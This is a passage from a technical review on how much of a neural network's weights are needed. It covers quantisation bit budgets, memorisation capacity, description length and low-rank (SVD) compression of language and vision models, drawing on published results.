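For a quadratic loss, a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ contributes ½·nβλᵢ/(nβλᵢ + γ) to this estimate. The fraction is close to 1 for a strongly curved direction, so the direction adds almost ½ however large its eigenvalue, because the weights move less far in steeper directions. Directions with eigenvalues well below γ/(nβ) add almost nothing. The estimate therefore depends on how many directions are strongly curved, whereas the effect of uniform random noise depends on the sum of their curvatures.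 With a million examples and γ = 1, the estimate for the second network in the table would be about 5 rather than 500.

The estimate is more useful than the exact coefficient if we want to ignore very weak directions, but its threshold depends on n and γ. If a model's eigenvalues decline as gradually as those Meterez and colleagues measured, changing either setting changes the number of directions counted.

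Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on networks without non-linearities, where theory gives the exact coefficient, and found them accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The exact coefficient isn't known for large transformers, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues checked the estimates indirectly in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They found that Pythia models with higher estimated coefficients tend to be harder to compress.

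## Rounding and storage: how many bits of each weight matter

Deleting a weight changes it by its full value, whereas rounding it changes it by at most half the gap between neighbouring allowed values. Under the quadratic approximation, the damage grows with the square of the change, so a network may need a weight but only its first few digits. Suppose the weights of a matrix have a standard deviation of s, and we round them to 16 evenly spaced values between −3s and 3s. The gap Δ is then 0.4s. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over a gap, their mean square is Δ²/12, or about 0.013s². Setting all the weights to zero would give a mean squared change of s², which is 75 times as large.

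Quantisation means rounding weights to a small set of values. Most of the experiments below quantise a finished model without training it further.

### Rounding a row of weights

The simplest method divides the weights by a common scale, rounds the results to whole numbers, and stores these with the scale. Four bits allow 16 codes, and a grid centred on zero uses 15 of them, from −7 to 7. The largest weight in the row below has size 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1.

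| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.70 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Stored code | 3 | −1 | 1 | −7 | 4 | 0 |
| Restored weight | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Error | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

With inputs of 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, rounding changes the output from 1.65 to 1.60. Deleting the fourth weight would change it to 0.95. Rounding also prunes any weight smaller than half a step, such as the last one, which becomes zero.

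The six codes take 24 bits, and a 16-bit scale brings the total to 40, or 6.7 bits per weight. In practice, more weights share each scale. In a group of 64, the scale adds 0.25 bits per weight, but outliers do more damage in larger groups. If the fourth weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1 and all the other weights in the row would round to zero.

If rounding errors behave like independent random noise, the expected rise in loss is Δ²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. Better methods choose the errors so that their effects partly cancel. The widely used GPTQ method rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. SparseGPT makes similar adjustments when it deletes weights.

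### How few bits are enough

Some of the stored bits are unnecessary even if every weight must be restored exactly. Developers usually store language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets a number's size) and seven for the mantissa (its digits). Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that the exponents in trained models take only about 40 of the 256 possible values and carry about 2.6 bits of information. Giving common exponents shorter codes reduces a weight to about 11 bits without changing the model's outputs.

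This saving is not evidence of what the model has learned, because random numbers from a normal distribution have almost the same exponent entropy as trained weights. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three trained models, and *LCT* (2026) reports 2.545 bits for the random numbers, which take 10.46 bits each in total.

How much further rounding can go depends on what must stay the same. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses two standards. The looser one requires the rounded model's benchmark scores to stay within the original model's run-to-run variation, which arises because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. The stricter one compares the two models' probabilities for each of the most likely next tokens and adds up the smaller probability for each token. This sum is the highest rate at which the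 two models could be made to pick the same token, and it must average at least 0.99.

Helcig and colleagues gave each layer its own bit width, from 2 to 8, depending on how much its rounding affected the outputs. Models met the looser standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight and the stricter one with 5 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B met the stricter standard at 5.5 bits with a grid fitted to the range of its weights, but needed 7.0 with a grid centred on zero. In the row above, a fitted grid would run from −0.70 to 0.44 in steps of 0.076, reducing the expected squared error by 42%.

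The two standards also give different results for a single model. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without compensating for the rounding error. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points, mostly because of a 2.4-point drop on one of them. On web text, cross-entropy rose by only 0.019, but the KL divergence from the original model was 0.045 and the most likely next token changed at 10.7% of positions.

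Rounding weights to four bits is now routine, but models still lose a lot of accuracy at two to three bits, as Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CurveTQ*. They write a layer's output error as ΣDᵢηᵢ², where ηᵢ is the rounding error in weight i after correction for earlier errors, and Dᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that error. Because a few inputs to a layer are very large, Dᵢ varies by orders of magnitude within a matrix. In theory, the best step size is proportional to 1/√Dᵢ, so a weight with 100 times the sensitivity needs steps one-tenth the size, which takes 3.3 more bits.

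Earlier 2-bit methods multiply the weights by a random rotation, which evens out these differences. Ding and colleagues instead use the sensitivities to choose the codes, and gained 1 to 3 points of accuracy over two leading methods on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Their format also stores scales and a starting value for each block of weights, which brings the total to about 2.3 bits per weight. The choice of method matters a great deal at 2 bits. *D²Quant* (2026) reports a perplexity of 14.10 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 20.24 for an earlier method.

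As with pruning, further training allows much stronger compression. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) trains models with their weights rounded, so that the weights can adapt. With 2-bit weights, LLaMA-2-7B reached a perplexity of 6.50 on WikiText-2, compared with 5.47 for the intact model. The one-shot pruning methods described earlier all did more damage when they deleted half of this model's weights. But as with retrained pruning, this result doesn't show that the finer digits of the original weights did nothing.

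### Why the errors do not pile up

Rounding Qwen3-32B's weights to 4 bits does little harm, even though it changes a typical weight matrix by roughly a tenth of its norm and the errors could build up over 64 layers. To test whether the small size of the weight errors is enough to explain this, Chen, Beyer and colleagues also rounded a randomly initialised copy of the model. The relative error in its weights was almost the same as in the trained model, but the error in its final activations was 5.5 times as large.

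In the trained model, the error each layer adds tends to point against the error from earlier layers. Over the first 48 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers added. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues removed the opposing part of the added error in layers 17 to 48, the relative error at the end nearly tripled. The model acquired this cancellation during training, although its training did not use rounded weights. The number of digits a weight needs therefore depends partly on how the rest of the network responds to errors.

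### Longer training and finer digits

Several studies find that models trained on more data tolerate less rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small language models on different amounts of text, rounded them, and fitted the rise in loss by

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are positive constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends mostly on the number of tokens per weight. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it. Beyond a certain amount of data, further training even makes the rounded model worse.

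*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) fits a similar law to more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints of Pythia models. The table shows the number of training tokens, in trillions, at which rounding would raise the loss by 0.2 according to the fitted law. The data stopped at 206 billion tokens and 12 billion weights, so many of these figures are extrapolations.

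| Weights in the model | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.0026 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 70 billion | 0.0071 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 405 billion | 0.015 | 2.6 | 48 |

In their law, the rise in loss is proportional to P^−5.5. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the rise by 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3. For simple rounding, the quadratic approximation would give 4.6 and 5.4, because the number of steps across the range falls from 15 to 7 and then to 3. At 2 bits, the loss therefore seems to grow faster than expected from the curvature at the trained weights. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues note that late in training the weights often change only from the third or fourth decimal place onward, and coarse rounding wipes out such changes.

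However, the amount of data may not be the main cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured rounding damage throughout the training of six families of open models, which had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In their own runs with a model of 160 million weights, the damage was about the same whether they began lowering the learning rate after 12 billion tokens, 100 billion, or somewhere in between.

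Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated the experiment of Kumar, Ankner and colleagues with a learning rate that stayed constant until a final decline. The damage no longer grew with more training data in the 160-million-weight model, and it grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight one. Like the damage, the trace of the Hessian stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, which fits the noise formula.

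The amount of training data probably still has some effect of its own, since the damage in the smaller model kept growing. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also found that the error from 4-bit rounding grows with the number of training tokens when models train with rounded weights and activations from the start. But comparing checkpoints from one training run can't separate the effect of more data from that of a falling learning rate. Developers normally lower the rate before they release a model, so finished models tend to need more bits per weight than those from the middle of training.

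### How many bits a weight can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits training can store in a model, rather than how many rounding can remove. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the sequences have no patterns, a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. A trained model that gives a sequence probability p could encode it in −log₂ p bits, so the number of bits it has stored about that sequence is 704 minus this number.

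As the number of sequences grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per weight for models trained with 16 bits per weight (BF16) and 3.83 for models trained with 32, so doubling the size of each weight raised capacity by only 9%. Both capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

The number of bits memorised per weight also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight when transformers memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per weight in a small set of weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

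Morris and colleagues used random data to exclude generalisation, which is most of what a useful language model learns. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and with more text they increasingly learned general patterns instead. The figure of 3.5 bits is therefore an estimate of what a weight can hold on average, and a model trained on ordinary text may hold less per weight.

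If such a model keeps its benchmark scores when its weights are rounded to 3.3 bits per weight, those scores depend on at most 3.3 bits of information per weight. This limit is close to the memorisation figure, but that may be a coincidence, since the memorisation figure comes from tiny models filled with random tokens and the rounding figure comes from large models trained on text.

### The shortest description of a network

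Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimizes the combined length of its own description and the data encoded with it. Suppose someone sends a model, followed by n texts encoded with the model's probabilities. Stating the weights more precisely lengthens the first part of this two-part code and shortens the second. Extra precision reduces the total length until the model's remaining error is about 1/n per text.

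Urdshals and colleagues extend this principle to networks with free directions. Their code uses fewer bits to describe a model when more of weight space behaves almost like it. The description takes log₂(V_total/V(ε)) bits, where V(ε) is the volume of the weight settings within a tolerance ε of the model. This is essentially the quantity that Scherlis and Belrose estimated. The whole message is about κ log₂ n bits longer than it would be under a code based on the true probabilities of the texts, where κ is the learning coefficient.

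If there are no free directions, this comes to ½ log₂ n bits per weight, or about 10 bits for a million texts. The two-weight network has one free direction, so it needs about 10 bits in total instead of 20. The theorem assumes that the texts are independent and that some setting of the weights gives their true probabilities. Neither condition holds exactly for language models.

A less formal argument applies the same idea to rounding. On a grid with spacing h, each of the d weights is known to within h, so the weights lie in a cell of volume h^d. Urdshals and colleagues require this volume to be no larger than V(ε), which shrinks roughly as ε^κ. The number of bits per weight, log₂(1/h), is then about

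b ≈ (κ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have a small enough volume but the wrong shape to fit inside the region within tolerance. In the two-weight network, that region is a long, thin strip along the direction (1, −1). The formula predicts that each weight needs half as many bits as the slope would need if stored as one number, but in the earlier example, rounding the weights separately took 6 bits each, compared with 5 for the slope. A rounding method can use the free direction only if it adjusts w₂ to compensate for the error in w₁, as GPTQ does within a layer.

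Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5, a generous tolerance that lets perplexity grow by 65%. Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. After the researchers left out some checkpoints, a straight line fitted this relation with an R² of at least 0.98 in each model. The fits were worse with a cruder method that stretched the grid of values to the largest weight instead of choosing the range that gave the lowest loss.

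Urdshals and colleagues also compressed the models by factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less of this compression too, but the relation flattened late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the close fits suggest. In most of the models, both the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed rise steadily during training, so anything else that grows during training might fit equally well. The estimates, which are in the hundreds, are also far too small for the formula. A coefficient of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would predict less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, while even a grid with only three values takes 1.6 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic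 for large networks and depend on the estimator's settings, and they use them mainly to compare checkpoints of the same model.

### Surplus precision and idle weights

A model that works with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 has 12 surplus bits per weight, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of its weights are idle. A matrix in which every weight needs 4 bits has the same average as one in which half the weights need 8 bits and the rest need none, but only the second contains idle weights. A format that gives every weight the same 4 bits uses them even for a weight that does nothing.

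Helcig and colleagues choose the bit width separately for each layer, which shows roughly where the surplus precision is. But a layer that tolerates 2 bits may still be essential, since 2 bits can preserve the signs and rough sizes of its weights. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly and doesn't show that any particular neuron, layer or direction is idle. It also leaves most of the connections in place, so explaining what a 4-bit model computes means accounting for almost as many weights as in the original.

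## Low-rank approximation: how much of each weight matrix is needed

Low-rank approximation removes whole directions from a weight matrix, so the layer no longer responds to some combinations of its inputs. Unlike rounding, it keeps full precision. It can find redundancy that pruning misses, because a matrix with no entries near zero can still contain directions that contribute almost nothing.

### Singular values and truncation

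The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The input directions vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the output directions uᵢ. The numbers sᵢ, called singular values, are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. An input of length 1 along vᵢ produces an output of length sᵢ along uᵢ. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero.

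Truncation keeps the first r terms and drops the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no other matrix of rank r is closer to W, as measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries. For the truncated matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2, with input directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Dropping the term with singular value 2 leaves a matrix with 2 in every position. Each entry is off by 1, so the total squared error is 4, which is the square of the dropped singular value.

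### Rank, storage and degrees of freedom

Truncating an m × n matrix to rank r doesn't change its number of entries. To save space, it must be stored as the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, which together hold r(m + n) numbers. Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues point out in *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* that this takes less space only if r is below mn/(m + n). For a 768 × 768 matrix, a common size in smaller transformers, the break-even rank is 384. Keeping half the rank therefore takes 384 × 1,536 = 589,824 numbers, as many as the full matrix.

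Those 589,824 numbers are not all independent, because we can multiply the first factor by any invertible r × r matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the product. Attention heads have the same symmetry. Subtracting the r² degrees of freedom in that choice of matrix leaves r(m + n − r). For r = 384 this is 442,368, or 75% of the original. Dropping half the singular values of this matrix saves no storage and removes only a quarter of its degrees of freedom.

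For any square matrix, the three measures are related as follows.

| Rank kept | Stored numbers saved | Degrees of freedom removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 40% | 49% |
| 20% | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 81% |

Research on compression usually reports the saving in storage. If a study reports removing 20% of a model's weights by SVD, it dropped 60% of the singular values of each square matrix. Elongated matrices lose a smaller share for the same saving, about 42% in the 4,096 × 11,008 feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-7B.

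### The noise edge

Before training, a weight matrix contains independent random numbers, so it practically always has full rank. If the entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ, random-matrix theory predicts that nearly all the singular values of a large m × n matrix lie between σ|√m − √n| and σ(√m + √n), spread according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. With σ = 0.02, the range is 0 to 1.11 for a 768 × 768 matrix and 0.55 to 1.66 for a 3,072 × 768 one.

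A singular value clearly above the upper edge is too large to come from independent noise, so it indicates learned structure. In a non-square matrix, a singular value clearly below the lower edge also indicates learned structure.

Most singular values of trained networks' weight matrices fall inside the range expected for random matrices. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that the statistics of most of these values match the predictions for random matrices. They also could not reject the hypothesis of randomness for most of the corresponding directions. Only the directions with the largest singular values deviated.

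The number of singular values above the edge also grows with the difficulty of the task. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) estimated σ from the bulk of each spectrum and added a small margin to the edge, because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, 51 of 1,024, 20 of 512 and 10 of 350 singular values exceeded the edge. With CIFAR10 photographs instead, the counts were 226, 95 and 61.

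In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) use the edge to guide pruning, but they don't claim that everything below it is noise and therefore idle. In one matrix of the image classifier ViT-B/16, the noise-like bulk was 99.73% of the spectrum and the predicted curve fitted well. In another it was 73% and the fit was poor. Relying directly on the edge to prune half of the classifier's weights, with brief fine-tuning, reduced accuracy from 85.11% to 82.57%. A method that used the edge only to set each layer's budget, and then restored useful weights, reached 83.27%.

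Weak learned components can be indistinguishable from noise in the singular values. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix with singular value θ to a random matrix. The theorem that Nishikawa and colleagues use implies that a separate singular value appears above the edge only if θ exceeds σ(mn)^¼. In the 768 × 768 example, this threshold is 0.55, half the edge of 1.11. A component below the threshold could still matter if the activations along its input direction are large.

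Components above the noise edge also contain some noise. Nishikawa and colleagues added two components, with strengths of 3 and 2, to random matrices whose noise edge was at 1.71. The squared cosine between the recovered and true output directions was 0.94 for the stronger component and 0.86 for the weaker one. Noise also inflates the large singular values, so the filter in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) shrinks them and removes the small ones.

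Singular values also don't show how a matrix lines up with its inputs. Rotating the input directions leaves every singular value unchanged, so a matrix can have exactly the same spectrum as a random matrix and still act on the data in a way that a random matrix would not.

A network can need even weights that are pure noise, because the rest of the network adapts to them. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) showed this in *Small Singular Values Matter* with small CIFAR10 classifiers. They trained one network normally, to an accuracy of 53.5%, and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, which reached 46%. They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of their sum was gone. The normal network still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy, even though those layers had learned nothing. The layer resets of Zhang, Bengio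 and Singer support this, since some layers tolerated a return to their own initial values but not to fresh random ones.

### Removing small singular values from transformers

Staats and colleagues also tested transformers. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, they sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much perplexity rose.

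Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in all the matrices. In the query, key and value matrices, which determine what each attention head looks for and passes on, the damage fell steadily as the removed singular values got smaller. The attention layers' output matrices, whose spectra had stayed close to those of random noise, were less sensitive overall. In the feed-forward layers, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups, so a rule that drops the smallest singular values first would remove some that matter.

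These feed-forward matrices aren't square, so a random one has no singular values close to zero. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can lower a particular singular value to weaken one direction relative to the others. The directions with unusually small singular values also lined up with principal directions of the layer's activations, which would be very unlikely by chance. If the activations along such a direction are large, even a small singular value leaves a sizeable output.

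A further experiment fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterward reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly during fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning repairs the damage when the removal comes first, just as retraining does after pruning. This explanation doesn't apply to the Pythia results, because no training followed the removal.

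### When truncation improves the answers

Some truncations improve a model's performance on a task. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced single matrices of language models with low-rank approximations, often dropping more than 90% of the singular values, without further training. Their method, LASER, searches for the matrix and rank that work best on validation data for each model and task.

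Low-rank truncation raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, from 13.1% to 24.0% on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. The gains came mostly from truncating later feed-forward layers, while truncating early ones did harm. The effect varied widely between models and tasks. Llama 2's accuracy on the same questions rose only from 35.6% to 37.6%. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on another question set, but rose from 70.9% to 97.5% at identifying a person's gender from a short biography.

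The dropped components did affect the model's predictions. GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when Sharma and colleagues truncated the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, and to 4.9 when they truncated the second. The larger increase is small, 0.04 in cross-entropy, but it comes from changing a single matrix. They also did the reverse, keeping only the components that truncation had removed from the matrix. On questions the model had answered correctly only after truncation, it then gave either very common words, such as "the", or wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language when the question asked for one.

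*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a similar explanation. The full model tends to continue with a generic word that often follows the preceding one, and truncating the feed-forward layer lets it give the answer suggested by the context instead. So the weights LASER removes do something unhelpful on these questions. They aren't irrelevant by the standard of unchanged outputs, because removing them changes the answers.

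The LASER and Pythia results are compatible because LASER searches for the single truncation that works best for one task, while the Pythia experiments change every layer at once and measure the average damage on ordinary text.

### Full-rank weights and low-rank activations

Plain truncation works badly on transformers because the singular values of their weight matrices decline slowly. Chen, Yu and colleagues found in *DRONE* that the larger half of the singular values in BERT's matrices makes up only about 60% of their sum. This slow decline is weak evidence of how many directions the model uses, because leftover randomness would produce it too. A matrix of pure noise with the same shape as BERT's feed-forward matrices (3,072 × 768) would give about 61%.

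Unlike the weights, the activations vary much more along some directions than others, because they come from text or images, whose features are correlated. In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) passed the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the classifier DeiT-B and counted how many directions held 90% of the squared size of each layer's outputs. The outputs needed a smaller share of the available directions than the weights did. *Lillama* (2024) and *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) report the same difference for language models.

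The contrast doesn't hold equally for all data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) attributes the high compressibility of time-series models to their low-rank inputs. After compression, one such model needed 81.4% less memory and predicted equally well. In the same analysis, high-rank inputs, which are typical of text and images, lead to attention matrices that are hard to compress.

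If a layer's inputs have no component along some direction, part of its weight matrix can change without affecting the outputs. Chen, Yu and colleagues give an example with a 5 × 5 matrix of rank five whose inputs all lie in a plane. A matrix of rank two produces the same outputs for all of those inputs.

Real activations rarely have directions with no variation, so a practical method must weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Data-aware methods look for the rank-r matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², where the columns of X are a layer's inputs on sample text. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) solves this by factoring XXᵀ as CCᵀ. For any matrix A, ‖AX‖² = ‖AC‖², so the problem becomes an ordinary low-rank approximation of WC. The method truncates the SVD of WC and multiplies the result by C⁻¹. Dropping a singular value of WC then adds exactly its square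 to the squared output error. Using C this way is called whitening, because C⁻¹X has equal variation in every direction and no correlations.

If the inputs to the earlier matrix, with singular values 4 and 2, have a standard deviation of 1 along (1, 1)/√2 and 10 along (1, −1)/√2, the two terms contribute outputs with standard deviations of 4 and 20. Plain truncation drops the second term, which has the smaller singular value, and loses 96% of the squared output, while whitened truncation drops the first and loses 4%.

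The choice of error measure corresponds to the choice of pruning score. ASVD scales each input by its average size, much as Wanda does, while the later SVD-LLM also accounts for correlations between inputs, as SparseGPT does. Khilar (2026) shows in *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* that error in the weights can be misleading. He compressed the attention output matrices of Pythia-1.4B to a quarter of their dimensions, using SVD-LLM and a method that chose directions jointly across layers. The joint method had 37% less error in the weights than SVD-LLM but three times as much error in the layers' outputs, and its perplexity was 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM.

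### Utilised rank

In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues use activations to measure how much of each weight matrix's rank is needed. For each layer, they find the main directions of the inputs and of the outputs on a dataset. They then replace the weight matrix W with P_T W P_S, where P_S removes everything outside the chosen input directions and P_T does the same for the outputs. For each projection, they search for the smallest number of directions that keeps the drop in validation accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The smaller of the two numbers is the layer's utilised rank. The mean layer utilisation is this rank divided by the largest possible rank, averaged over layers.

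The table shows results for ImageNet classifiers. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned the compressed networks before measuring their accuracy.

| Network | Mean layer utilisation | Weights stored | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 35% | 48% | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 20% | 25% | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50 | 60% | 83% | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| Swin-Tiny | 65% | 86% | 81.2 | 81.3 |

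The original weights of ViT-B/16 use 94% of the available rank, where rank is the number of singular values needed to keep 99.99% of the sum of their squares. A 768 × 3,072 matrix that uses 35% of its available rank still has 41% of its degrees of freedom, so 35% utilisation doesn't mean that 65% of the weights are idle.

The figures also depend heavily on the tolerance, which is the accuracy loss allowed per projection. ViT-B/16 has about 50 layers with two projections each, so a tolerance of 0.1 points permits a total loss of about 10 points, which fine-tuning then has to recover. With a tolerance of 0.01 points, the compressed network keeps 76% of its weights and is 0.4 points more accurate than the original after fine-tuning. With 0.5 points, it keeps 31% and ends up less than a point below the original. The measure therefore partly reflects how well the network can adjust to losing a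 direction.

Utilisation rises with the complexity of the data. It was 10 to 20 percentage points higher on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, than on CIFAR10. VGG11 and VGG19, convolutional networks with 9 and 20 million weights, both shrank to about 2.5 million on CIFAR10. A vision transformer pretrained on a much broader collection of images had a utilisation of 69% when Garg and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a new output layer for ImageNet. Fine-tuning all of its weights on ImageNet lowered its utilisation, especially in the later layers. The low utilisation of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 thus seems to come from training large networks on one comparatively narrow task.

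A moderate reduction needs less retraining. Yu and Wu removed a third of DeiT-B's weights, using 2,000 unlabelled images both to find the directions and to fine-tune, and accuracy fell by 0.23 points.

### Low-rank language models

Language models tolerate low-rank approximation less well. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2, where the intact model has a perplexity of 5.68. The percentages refer to stored weights. The results for the first three methods come from the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and the others come from *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). SAES-SVD also corrects for errors passed on from earlier layers. The three-level method starts with whitened truncation, then trains the low-rank factors, first within each block of layers and then on the loss of the whole model.

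| Weights removed | Plain SVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM | SAES-SVD | Three-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,061 | 11.14 | 7.94 | 7.17 | 6.47 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 1,407 | 13.11 | 10.4 | 7.72 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 57,057 | 42.30 | 22.0 | 11.4 |

Truncation that takes the inputs into account leaves a working model where plain truncation ruins it. With 20% of the weights removed, plain truncation and SVD-LLM keep the same number of directions in each matrix, so the large gap between their results comes from which directions they keep. Plain truncation does less damage to larger models. At the same 20%, it gave a perplexity of 946 for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion one and 11.3 for the 65-billion one.

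Whitened truncation gives the best possible approximation of each matrix for its own inputs. But Zhang, Feng and colleagues reduced the perplexity at 60% from 42.1 to 19.1 by training within blocks, and to 11.4 by training the whole model, without adding rank. They used only 256 passages, about half a million tokens. Much of the damage therefore came from errors that interact across matrices, and the remaining weights could learn to compensate for them. As with pruning, results after further training don't show which directions the original model left unused.

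The passages came from WikiText-2 itself, and the compressed models do much worse on other text. With 20% of the weights removed by the three-level method, cross-entropy rises by 0.13 on WikiText-2 but by 0.61 on C4, a collection of web pages. *Swift-SVD* (2026) reports the reverse, a model calibrated on C4 that got worse on WikiText-2. Many of the directions that seemed to do nothing are therefore used on other kinds of text. Results on the same text can also be hard to compare. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) gives a perplexity of 9.07 for its method with 40% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, but the comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues lists it at 13.5.

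Deleting individual weights does less harm than removing whole directions from a weight matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, the low-rank method SVD-LLM raised perplexity from 5.47 to 8.50 when it removed 20% of the weights. Wanda, which deletes individual weights, raised it only to 6.92 when it removed 50%. SVD-LLM therefore increased cross-entropy almost twice as much while removing less than half as many weights. Most of the redundancy in these models is not in whole directions that a matrix could do without.

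Some weight matrices are more redundant than others, so *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) gives each matrix its own compression ratio. The number of directions a matrix seems to need also depends on how its rows and columns are scaled. *SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns a scaling that concentrates each matrix in fewer singular values, applies it before truncation, and undoes it afterwards.

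Surplus rank and surplus precision are at least partly separate. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reduced a model to 60% of its weights and then rounded it to 4 bits. The rounding raised its perplexity only from 11.27 to 11.99.

Full rank may be more useful during training than afterwards. Kamalakara and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with every layer factorised into two thin matrices. The models did significantly better when they trained with ordinary matrices for 40,000 steps before training in factorised form for 200,000 steps. As with lottery tickets, a small form that works at the end of training isn't necessarily a good starting point for training.

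### Simple changes to weights

Research on fine-tuning also uses low-rank matrices, but to represent a change to the weights rather than the weights themselves. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W₀. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the entries in W₀. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes LoRA as a way to fine-tune transformers with limited data or computing power.

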